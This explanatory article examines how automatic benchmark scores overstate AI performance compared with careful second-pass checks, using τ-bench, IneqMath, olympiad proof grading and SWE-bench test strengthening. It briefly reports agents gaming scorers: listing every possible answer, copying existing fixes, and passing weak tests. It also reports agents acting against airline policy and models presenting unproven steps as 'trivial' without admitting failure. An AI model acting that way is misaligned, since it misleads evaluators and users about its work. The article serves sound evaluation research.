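# When automatic scores and careful checks of AI answers disagree, and how to measure the gap

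## What a cheap metric and a second-pass check each measure

Developers, buyers and regulators learn what an AI model can do mostly by giving it tasks and marking the results. A program usually does the marking. It may compare the model's final answer with a key, run the code the model wrote, or search a database for the booking the customer wanted. The model's score is the share of tasks marked correct. The program checks only part of what the model produced. When someone reviews the same answers slowly, with a fuller list of what a good answer needs, some of the passes turn out to be failures. Sometimes the top-scoring model also turns out not to be the best.

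### How an evaluation works

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives definitions that fit most of the field. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at it is a *trial*, and because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often run several. A *grader*, or scorer, is the logic that marks some aspect of the performance. Many evaluations now concern *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a booking system. An agent leaves behind a *transcript*, the complete record of what it wrote and did, and an *outcome*, the final state of its environment. The transcript can conflict with the outcome. For example, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

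A *benchmark* is a collection of tasks together with its scorer. The evaluator averages the scorer's marks, usually into one pass rate per model, and a *leaderboard* ranks the models by that rate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment.

Evaluators automate marking because checking every answer by hand would take too long. Running ten models five times each on a benchmark of 500 tasks produces 25,000 answers. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years, and would have more to mark when the next model came out. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of graders written in code, and expense and slowness among the weaknesses of human graders. METR, a research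 organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* that software tests are reusable, run quickly and need no manual review.

Repeatability matters as much as cost. Two experts may mark the same essay differently, and so may one expert on different days. A string comparison always scores the same answer the same way, so scores from different months and laboratories can be compared.

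Official guidance supports automated evaluation, with reservations. The US standards institute NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, goes further in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It warns that choosing to automate draws evaluators towards what a machine can easily score, and tells them to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

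### Three families of cheap metric

A *cheap metric* is an automatic score that reads only part of an answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the scoring methods of ten well-known benchmarks into fairly narrow categories. Three broader categories, based on what the scorer reads, are enough here.

Some scorers check only the final answer, as is usual for mathematics problems, factual questions and multiple choice. The program either extracts the answer from the reply and compares it with the key, or just searches the reply for the key's text. Neither method checks the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a sound derivation. The text search also ignores the rest of the reply. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass some tasks by listing every possible answer.

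Other scorers run the model's code on chosen inputs and check whether it behaves as expected. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most cited programming benchmarks, takes real problem reports from public Python projects and accepts a repair if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still do. Such a scorer does not check how the code behaves on inputs that the tests omit, or any quality that does not show when the code runs. METR gives the example of documentation. Documentation is ordinary prose, and nobody can easily write a test for whether it is clear.

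The remaining family of metrics checks the end state. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, an agent plays a customer-service clerk for an airline or a shop. It talks with a simulated customer and can change records, and at the end the scorer compares the database with a correct copy. The scorer doesn't check how the agent reached that state, including whether it had the authorisation it needed before it touched an account or what it told the customer. A narrow comparison can also miss damage elsewhere, so Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to compare the records that should have stayed the same as well as those that should have changed.

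Kirgis and colleagues describe the common weakness as a loss of information. A single pass-or-fail bit leaves out the actions and reasoning that led to it. An agent that fixes a bug by understanding the fault gets the same score as one that finds somebody else's repair in the project's history and copies it.

### The second pass, and constraints that the metric does not test

A *second-pass check* is a slower assessment of the same answer against a fuller list of requirements. Experts, additional programs or a *model judge* (a language model that grades answers) can carry it out. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) builds such a check on top of τ-bench. GPT-5 receives the airline's or shop's written policy, the correct solution and the entire transcript, and traces each failure to a particular turn of the conversation.

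A longer reading is no substitute for a fuller list of things to check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled a reservation against policy. A comparison of databases correctly failed the agent, but a model judge read the conversation, which had gone smoothly and ended politely, and passed it. The judge and the database comparison agreed on only 56.2% of 2,160 episodes. A sound second-pass check therefore keeps whatever the cheap metric already tests and adds to it.

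A *hidden constraint* is a requirement that a good answer must meet but the cheap metric does not test. The model may or may not know about it. In τ-bench, the agent receives the policy before it starts. If the policy requires authorisation for a change and the scorer checks only the database, an agent that makes the change without authorisation has made a mistake that the scorer cannot detect. If nobody told the model about the requirement, it is less clear whether breaking it counts as a mistake.

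In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) took 49 small programming problems, deleted some of the requirements from each description, and gave two models the shortened text with one visible test. They then ran further tests for the deleted requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 passed the visible test more than 92% of the time, but on average 54.5% of Claude's passing solutions and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke at least one deleted requirement.

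Those figures are less damning once the deleted rules are considered. One problem asked for a function that swaps upper and lower case in a string. The deleted rule was that a string with no letters should come back reversed, so that "1234" becomes "4321". A programmer would have no reason to guess that, and all five solutions missed it. Another problem asked for the prime factors of a number, with a deleted rule that they should be in ascending order. Every solution complied, because the standard method produces them in that order. A third asked for the unique elements of a list, again with ascending order deleted, and every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. Keeping the original order would have been just as natural, and the visible test used a list that was already sorted.

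So the rates in *DevIntent* reflect at least as much how much the descriptions left out as how carelessly the models worked. Haing and colleagues acknowledge that one person's judgement determined what counted as the developer's intent, and they offer the rate as a relative diagnostic.

A failure should count against the model only if the instructions stated the requirement or a competent reader could have inferred it. A solution that leaves "1234" alone is useless to the person who wanted it reversed, but the fault lies in the instructions, so a check meant to judge models should leave out requirements that were neither stated nor inferable. For doubtful cases, a workable standard from Anthropic is that two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict on a good task.

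A *false pass* is an answer that the cheap metric accepts and a correct second-pass check rejects. In a *false fail*, the metric rejects an answer that meets the requirements. Unstated rules also cause false fails when the metric tests for them. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without specifying where to save it. The tests checked only one location, so a correct script saved elsewhere failed.

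Another of Anthropic's cases is more debatable. Its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in τ²-bench's airline policy and used it to help the customer. The scorer marked this wrong, though Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user than the benchmark's own. The airline might disagree, so whether this was a false fail depends on whose requirements go on the list.

### Ten answers, marked twice

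In an invented example, a model answers ten questions about a company's annual report. Its instructions are to give each figure and the page number where it appears. The answer key contains only the figures.

Eight of the ten figures match the key, so the cheap metric gives 80%. A clerk then looks up the cited pages and finds that five of the eight matching answers cite a page that contains the figure. The other three fail, as do the two answers with wrong figures, so the second-pass check gives 50%.

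The *gap* is the metric's pass rate minus the second-pass check's pass rate, and it measures how much too high the published score is. Here it is 30 percentage points. The *false-pass share* is the fraction of answers accepted by the metric that the check rejects, so it measures how often a pass can't be trusted. Here it is 3 in 8, or 37.5%. If there are no false fails, the gap equals the metric's pass rate times the false-pass share: 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30.

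The violation rates in *DevIntent* are false-pass shares, averaged over problems. Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time, so its 54.5% violation rate corresponds to a gap of roughly 51 points.

False fails break the simple relation. Suppose one of the two answers the metric rejected gave the figure as "4.2 million" where the key has "4,200,000", and cited the right page. The clerk accepts it, so the second-pass rate rises to 60% and the gap shrinks to 20 points, even though the metric has made one more mistake. In a larger set, equal numbers of false passes and false fails would cancel out, leaving a gap of zero for a metric that is wrong about many answers. An evaluator therefore needs to count the two kinds of error separately, even when only a sample of answers can go through the slower check.

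### Scores that are too high, and models in the wrong order

When a cheap metric and a second-pass check disagree, the metric's scores may be too high, and it may also put the models in the wrong order. The order can be right even when every score is badly inflated. The following example scores three invented models with a cheap metric and then with a second-pass check, under two assumptions about how the inflation is spread across them.

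| Model | Cheap metric | Check, if inflation is even | Check, if inflation is uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 40% |

With even inflation, each model loses 20 points and A still leads B, which leads C. With uneven inflation, A loses 35 points, B loses 10 and C loses 20, which puts B first. Two models change places only when the higher-scoring one loses more points than the other, by a margin larger than its lead. A led B by 10 points but loses 25 more points than B, so it finishes 15 behind. C loses 10 more points than B, but C was already last, so it stays behind B.

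Unequal gaps can also leave the models' order unchanged. If the check rejected a quarter of each model's accepted answers and there were no false fails, the three would score 60%, 52.5% and 45%, still in the same order.

Whether it's enough to know which model is better depends on the decision. Inflated scores are still useful for choosing between models A and B, as long as the better model scores higher. But someone deciding whether A can answer customers without supervision needs to know how good its answers actually are.

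Wrong rankings do occur in practice. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while a working agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. This shows only that the metric permits an absurd ranking, since nobody would enter a do-nothing agent in a competition. But they also reported that 24% of the top fifty positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which ranks real entrants, were incorrect because the tests had passed faulty repairs.

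The gap between an automatic score and a careful check also doesn't stay the same once it has been measured. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank of England, where he was an adviser, had found a stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and in 1971 used it to argue for lifting direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years the relation broke down for the broad measure of money, which the Bank preferred, though it held for the narrow measure. Much the same happened in other developed countries, where the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator. Goodhart turned this observation into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia.

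A statistical regularity may be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, apply the idea to AI benchmarks. They treat benchmark scores as useful evidence that can stop reflecting the ability they stand for once developers use them to select or train models.

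## Correct final answers with faulty reasoning

A program that marks a mathematics problem by its final answer usually looks for the answer in a closing phrase or box that the instructions asked for. It then removes spaces and differences of notation and compares the result with the key. 1/√2 and √2/2 are the same number, so a program that compared only the text would reject a correct answer. Some benchmarks therefore use a language model to judge whether the two expressions are equal.

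A grader that checks only the final answer can give credit for faulty reasoning. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) includes a GPT-4o solution that contradicts itself but is still marked correct. The problem concerns a triangle whose sides a, b and c add up to 3, and asks which sign belongs between a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 and 13/3. GPT-4o calculated (1/2)³ as 1/6 instead of 1/8 and concluded that the expression is always at least 79/18, which is slightly more than 13/3. It then observed that the expression equals exactly 13/3 when every side is 1. Both statements can't be true, but GPT-4o chose ≥, which matches the answer key.

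### Right answers without a proof

A model can also reach the right answer with correct arithmetic but no proof. Asked to compare two expressions in three positive numbers, GPT-4.1 tried 1, 1, 1 and found the expressions equal. It then tried 1, 4, 16 and a few other sets, found the first expression smaller each time, and answered ≤. The answer was correct, but a handful of trials can't rule out an exception. On another problem, o3-mini added three rounded decimals for one choice of values, got a total well above 1, and concluded that the inequality was true for all values.

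o4-mini's shortcut looks more like mathematics. It had to find the largest value of a certain sum of products of five positive numbers that add up to 5. The sum stays the same if the five numbers all move round one place, so o4-mini argued that the maximum must occur where they are equal, at 1 each. This gives 5, the right answer. But the principle is false. For two positive numbers that add up to 2, x² + y² stays the same when x and y change places, and it is smallest, not largest, where they are equal.

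Such shortcuts often work because olympiad inequalities tend to reach their extreme values at simple points. A student who wanted only the answer might sensibly use them. But they don't prove the answer, and anyone who uses the model's argument on a new problem needs a proof.

### IneqMath

Sheng and colleagues built a benchmark called IneqMath to measure how often right answers rest on bad arguments. Inequality problems normally require a proof, so they removed part of each statement to give the problem a short answer. For example, "Prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b" can become a problem of finding the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds, or a multiple-choice question about which sign belongs between a + b and 2√(ab). The test set has 200 new problems, 96 about constants and 104 about signs. Medallists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad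 (IMO) wrote them, and a separate group of experts had to agree unanimously that each was sound.

Five model judges mark each solution. One compares the final answer with the key. The toy-case judge looks for general conclusions drawn from particular values, and the logical-gap judge looks for important steps that the solution skips or states without justification. The approximation judge looks for rounded decimals used in place of exact values. The calculation judge picks out numerical equations and writes a short program to check them. *Overall accuracy* is the share of solutions that all five accept. This is a *gate*, a scoring rule under which an answer succeeds only if it meets every listed requirement. The instructions asked every model for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps".

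Before settling on five judges, Sheng and colleagues tried having a single general-purpose model check the answer and look for all four kinds of flaw at once. Its verdicts agreed poorly with the human labels on 80 solutions.

They then tested 29 models, the newest from spring 2025, and published detailed results for 24. On average, these 24 models found the right answer 43.0% of the time and passed the gate 5.0% of the time. The table below shows eight of them, with the gap and false-pass share calculated from the two scores.

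| Model | Answer accuracy | Overall accuracy | Gap (points) | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 65.5 | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 49.5 | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 54.5 | 87% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 53.0 | 85% |
| Grok 3 | 54.5% | 3.5% | 51.0 | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 34.5 | 92% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 16.0 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 | 14% |

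Logical gaps were the most common flaw. On average across the 24 models, the judges found them in 85.0% of solutions, reliance on toy cases in 59.7%, improper approximations in 26.9% and miscalculations in 6.8%. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, and one solution can have several flaws.

Blind guessing explains little of the gap. Always choosing the most frequent answer would score only 18% on the whole test. The gap was also wider on problems that ask for a constant (42.9 points) than on the multiple-choice problems, which ask for a sign (33.5 points). If lucky guesses were the main cause, the reverse should be true. The models evidently did enough work to find the right constant but then failed to show that it was right.

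Gemini 2.5 Pro's tiny gap seems to come from a length limit rather than sound reasoning. Sheng and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by default, and several of the models apparently ran out of tokens. The public IneqMath leaderboard includes runs with higher limits.

| Model | Answer, 10,000 tokens | Overall, 10,000 tokens | Higher limit | Answer, higher limit | Overall, higher limit |
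|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 30,000 | 68.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 28.0% | 30,000 | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 40,000 | 72.0% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.0% | 4.5% | 40,000 | 73.0% | 9.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 40,000 | 68.0% | 7.5% |

With more tokens, Gemini's gap grew from 1 point to 24.5 points, and o1 produced more correct answers but no more sound solutions. The original table therefore distorts the comparison between models, as does any rank correlation (a measure of how far two orderings agree) computed from it.

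Even with the higher limits, answer accuracy does not show how much the five models differ. Their answer accuracies lie within 6.5 points of one another, but their overall accuracies range from 7.5% to 47.0%. Grok 4 has the highest answer accuracy on the leaderboard, 76.0%, but an overall accuracy of 8.0%.

### How far to trust the step judges

These results depend on five language-model judges assessing proofs correctly. The final-answer judge matched the human labels on all 80 labelled solutions. The logical-gap and approximation judges matched them on 96%, the toy-case judge on 91% and the calculation judge on only 71%.

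A sound solution must pass every judge in the gate, so the chance of wrongly rejecting it grows with each judge. Based on the published figures, each step judge seems to have accepted 97% or 98% of the solutions that people considered sound on the point it checked. If the judges err independently, a solution that is sound on all four points passes with probability 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 91%. Correcting for that alone would raise o1's score from 8.0% to 8.8%, which barely narrows the gap.

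The calculation judge errs mostly in the other direction. Its precision and recall imply that it passed roughly 22 of the 32 solutions in which people had found a calculation error. It can test only the equations it extracts, and in one published case it extracted only one of seven equations and missed a wrong sum in the last. The true rate of miscalculation is therefore probably much higher than 6.8%, and some solutions that passed the gate should have failed.

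There is better reason to doubt the logical-gap judge, which made most of the rejections. Sheng and colleagues compared several models for this judge on the same 80 solutions they used to report its accuracy. Agreement with people ranged from 65% for GPT-4o mini to 96% for o4-mini, which they chose. Because they picked the best of several results on a small sample, the 96% probably overstates o4-mini's accuracy. What counts as a gap is also partly a matter of taste, since every written proof leaves something to the reader. The approximation judge's rules are also stricter than ordinary practice. They forbid any arithmetic on rounded values, although a mathematician can use decimals rigorously by keeping track of the possible error.

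A missing step does not prove that the model had no reason for it. In one case o4-mini wrote that "checking the second derivative" confirmed a minimum, without showing the derivative. When asked to criticise its own solution, it identified the omission and supplied a correct argument, so it could do the mathematics it had left out. But one round of self-criticism raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 43% to 48% on 40 problems, or about two more problems, so it would be rash to attribute most of the gap to terse writing.

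### Proofs marked by people

Human graders found the same weakness. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added five others later, including the four that scored best. Two graders marked each problem, all of them former IMO team members or people with similar experience. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42, and seven models averaged 2.0 or less. Some of these models matched top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number.

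The graders saw the flaws that IneqMath's judges look for. Models assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, and o3-mini in particular called essential steps "trivial". The graders also saw the opposite problem when QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a problem's conditions, but put only the number 2 in its answer box. A final-answer match would have counted that as a plain error. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for a boxed final answer.

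The olympiad results can't show the size of the gap, because olympiad problems are harder than those in the numerical contests. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) compared answers and proofs on the same problems. They took 112 problems with numerical or other short answers from recent competitions, kept the solutions with correct answers, and had people grade the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 found the right answer about equally often. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

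Those losses are smaller than IneqMath's, even with the higher token limits. The problems differ, and the graders were instructed to allow minor omissions. But o3 loses more than Gemini on both benchmarks, one graded by people and the other by models, so the difference is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the judges.

Human graders also make mistakes. Two graders independently marked about a tenth of the corpus's 5,062 proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader independently errs with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. Grading errors may therefore explain much of Gemini's 8% loss, but o3's loss is far too large for them to explain much of it.

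Incorrect solutions rarely include an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found such an admission in only 114, of which o3 wrote 109.

### Newer models

The newest models on the IneqMath leaderboard date from August 2025. The best evidence on later models comes from *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models for full solutions to 382 competition problems that have final answers. A solution counted as correct only if a model judge found the answer right and the argument complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave correct solutions to 93.4% of the problems and GPT-5.4 to 86.3%.

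These figures limit how large the gap can be. At most 6.6% of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions could have had the right answer and failed on the argument, even if it found every answer. For GPT-5.4 the limit is 13.7 points. The test is less strict than IneqMath's, and the judge's verdicts matched a stronger model's on 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions, after people had settled the disagreements. The judge's 6.5% error rate is about as large as GPT-5.6-Sol's maximum gap. Still, the leading models can't have a gap close to Grok 3 mini's 65 points on problems of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 60.7%, so its gap could be anywhere from zero to 39.3 points.

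A proof with the right final answer can still fail because of how it is written. When Petrov and colleagues told models to be extremely brief, accuracy fell by 10.9 points for the median model and 31.7 for the worst affected. The models skipped steps that were not obvious or asserted them without proof.

As more proofs become correct, differences among the correct ones matter more. To measure wordiness, the same researchers had a model shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct solutions were on average 3.5 times longer than necessary. A model's accuracy was only weakly related to how concise or easy to follow its proofs were. Such comparisons make sense only after a correctness check. When the researchers included incorrect solutions, several weaker models rose in the ratings, because a vague wrong argument can be short and simple.

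### Proofs that a machine can check

With a proof assistant such as Lean, graders don't have to argue over what counts as a gap. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows by permitted rules from the axioms or from earlier results. This check is as easy to run and as repeatable as matching a final answer, but it covers the entire derivation, so it would reject a solution that tried three values and assumed the general result.

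The same approach works for much smaller languages. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) sets problems in elementary logic, using a notation that fits in a short prompt. Its checker allows minor slips of notation and identifies the first real error. Models often wrote a faulty step in a proof and then rejected the same step when they saw it alone. So at least some bad steps come from carelessness in a long argument rather than a lack of knowledge.

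Formal proof checking gives no credit to a model that has found a sound argument but can't express it formally. With the provers available in 2025, the gap between written and formal proofs was large. Dekoninck and colleagues had people mark Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary written proofs on 114 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on an undergraduate competition, and almost 83% were correct. The best formal prover in their comparison solved less than 19% of the benchmark, though a private system that worked in many steps reached 50%. When the IneqMath team translated its own problems into Lean, the best prover it tried solved 14.0%, with 32 attempts at each.

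Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what the problem's author meant. Suppose the problem is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. The answer is 2, and a faithful formal version must state both that the inequality holds when C is 2 and that it fails somewhere for every larger C. If the translator omits the second part, Lean will accept a proof for C = 1, which is true but doesn't answer the question. A misprint can do more damage. If the conditions require three positive numbers to add up to −1, no such numbers exist, so every conclusion about them follows logically and Lean would accept a proof of it.

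The hidden constraint is now in the statement. Someone still has to compare the formal version with the original problem, but that usually means reading a few lines instead of what might have been several pages of proof.

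## Code that passes the tests and is still wrong

Programming benchmarks run a model's code rather than compare it with a reference solution, because two correct programs can look nothing alike and a comparison would reject many good answers. SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, contains 2,294 repair tasks from 12 widely used Python projects. Companies compete on its leaderboards. Martinez and Franch (2026) found in *What's in a Benchmark?* that companies had submitted 74 of the 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

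### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each task comes from a past fix to a software project. Someone reported a problem, called an *issue*, and a developer submitted the fix along with tests for it. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a *patch*, a set of edits to that code, without seeing the tests.

The scorer applies the patch and runs the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the tests that failed before the patch show whether it solves the problem, and the tests that passed before it show whether it has broken anything else. A patch must pass all of them.

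The Verified version is a selection of 500 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers per task, to filter out those with vague issues or unfair tests.

If the tests are fair, a correct patch will pass them, since failing one means the patch has left the problem unsolved or damaged something else. But a wrong patch can pass too. The developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, which colleagues could also read, not to catch every mistake that other people, or thirty different AI agents, might make. The tests also leave out much of what a project's maintainers consider before they merge a patch.

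### Lines that never run, and lines that run unchecked

A test can miss a mistake because it never runs the faulty line. To resolve an issue in the plotting library seaborn, an agent from IBM had to add handling of missing data to a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The agent removed the missing values from x and y separately, and made the function stop with an error if the two lists then had different lengths. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UTBoost* that the original test had missing values in both x and y. The lists evidently stayed equally long, so the test never ran the line that raises the error, which does run when a value is missing only from x.

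A test can also run the faulty line and miss the mistake. Astropy, a library for astronomers, reads a file format in which the word "NO" marks a missing value. One issue was a request to accept the word in any mix of capital and small letters. The human fix converts each word to capitals and compares it with "NO". *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty patch that accepts only "NO" and "no". The tests use only those two spellings, so the faulty line runs and gives the right result, but the patch still fails on a file containing "No".

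Yu and colleagues use *coverage gap* for code that the tests never run, and *semantic blind spot* for code that the tests run without exposing its mistake. Ordinary tools can find coverage gaps by recording which lines run, but they can't find semantic blind spots, because a set of tests can run every line of a program while checking almost nothing.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

The SWE-ABS method adds tests to existing benchmark tasks. A language model (GPT-5 in the main experiment) receives the issue, the human fix and the existing tests, then writes new tests that include unusual cases.

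Because the model has seen the human fix, it may write tests that only that fix can pass. One of its tests for Astropy required an error message to match word for word. The model therefore reviews its tests and loosens any that check for details the issue doesn't require. The revised Astropy test checks only for a few key words and the names of the columns. The human fix must still pass every revised test.

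A program then finds the code that the fix could affect. It traces variables from the changed lines back to the lines that set their values and forward to the lines that use them. It stays within the same function or class, because tracing a whole project would take too much computing. SWE-ABS measures what share of these relevant lines the tests run. If there are 20 and the tests run 15, coverage is 75%, and the model writes more tests to reach the other five.

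To find the tests' blind spots, a model writes up to two faulty versions of the human fix for each task, called *mutants*, that pass the existing tests. The Astropy patch that accepts only "NO" and "no" was one of them. Three language models then vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the human fix. The second question matters because a model sometimes fails to introduce the bug it describes. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the model described a bug but had only deleted a comment.

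If a mutant behaves differently from the human fix but still passes, the tests miss that difference, and the model writes a test that the human fix passes and the mutant fails. If a mutant behaves the same as the human fix but fails, some test is too strict, and the model loosens it.

In one example, the task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to a PostgreSQL program, so that it uses an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. Environment variables must be text, so the human fix converts the password to text with `str(passwd)`. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so a patch could pass with or without the conversion. The new test uses a number as the password. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed the original test but failed the new one, including one from the agent at the top of the leaderboard.

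It's debatable whether those 25 patches were wrong. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the new test follows a detail of the human fix. A careful programmer might have added the conversion, but it would also have been reasonable to assume that passwords are text.

An agent's patch for another Django task was more clearly wrong. The administration pages showed the "Save as new" button to users who had permission to change records, and the issue said the button should depend on permission to add them. The agent's patch required both permissions. It passed because no original test included a user who could add records but not change them.

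### What the stronger tests found

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and 251 of the 500 tasks had at least one rejected patch. Agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The table shows seven of the 30 agents, with the false-pass share calculated from the two scores, assuming every rejection was right.

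| Agent | Original tests | Stronger tests | Loss (points) | False-pass share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 16.6 | 21% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0 | 16% | 2 → 1 |
| TRAE, June 2025 | 75.2% | 58.0% | 17.2 | 23% | 7 → 18 |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 10.8 | 14% | 8 → 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 10.6 | 15% | 20 → 11 |
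| Bloop | 71.2% | 59.6% | 11.6 | 16% | 25 → 14 |
| Warp, June 2025 | 71.0% | 52.6% | 18.4 | 26% | 26 → 30 |

All 30 agents changed rank, but the two rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The original scores lay within 8.4 points of one another, so small differences in how many points each agent lost were enough to reorder them. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code came fifth instead of fourth by 0.2 points, the equivalent of one task.

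Yu and colleagues also retested 29 models that had used only a command line, with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. No model moved more than three places, and the published ranks before and after retesting have a correlation of about 0.99. Weak tests affected the order of the top models far more than the measured difference between strong and weak models.

Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. The logic was wrong in 47, as with the two permissions in Django, and 35 fixed only part of the problem. Most of the rest had narrower errors, such as a wrong data type or a mishandled empty input.

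UTBoost, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, found much less. It uses GPT-4o to decide where new tests belong and write them, then runs those tests on both the human fix and the agent's patch. If the results differ, two people decide whether the original tests were too weak. The UTBoost team found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and these tests had let through 92 wrong patches.

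The same project also found a more mundane fault in SWE-bench's scorer, which reads test results from a log. When a log entry ran over two lines, the scorer could record the wrong test name. Fixing this revealed 79 wrongly accepted patches.

On the newer set of 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105, spread over 10 tasks, and lowered the average score by 0.7 points. SWE-ABS used a better test writer and showed it the human fix, which probably explains much of the difference between the two. GPT-5's first batch of tests already rejected patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for unreached lines raised the number to 198, and adding mutants raised it to 251. The whole process cost about $2.50 a task, or $1,250 for the benchmark, and anyone can now rerun the tests automatically.

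### Whether the new tests reject good patches

The 19.8% is only as reliable as the new tests. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand for all 500 tasks, and in 53 they found tests that enforced a detail of the human fix. In one of these tasks, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display raw bytes. The human fix stopped the crash and also cut the displayed value to 42 characters, which the issue did not require. A new test checked for that limit, so a patch that stopped the crash but displayed more characters would have failed. The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating their main results.

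Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, which is still 15.2% of the full set. The average loss falls from 14.6 points to 11.2. False passes would therefore be common even if every rejection on those tasks were a mistake.

But the 53 tasks remain unusual after the correction. The difference between the two totals implies that the corrected tests still rejected 501 patches, on 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 46% of the other 447 tasks. The original tests for these 53 tasks may have been especially weak, or some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

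Inspecting tests is also an imperfect way to find out whether they reject good patches, because the inspector has to imagine solutions they haven't seen. A more convincing check would give experts a random sample of accepted and rejected patches, without the verdicts, and ask which were correct. The review of 100 rejected patches was designed to classify errors instead, and its published categories don't include one for correct patches.

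Yu and colleagues also compared the model judges' verdicts on 100 mutants with human labels and found 98% agreement. This is good evidence that the judges classify mutants correctly, but mutants start from the human fix. An agent may solve the same problem with a quite different design, and a test can accept every equivalent mutant and still reject that design.

The loss also depends on which model writes the tests. On the same 50 tasks, it averaged 19.4 points when GPT-5 wrote the tests and 15.9 when the open-source model GLM-4.7 did. An estimate of 15% to 20% for the false-pass share among leading agents seems reasonable, provided the manual inspection caught most of the over-strict tests.

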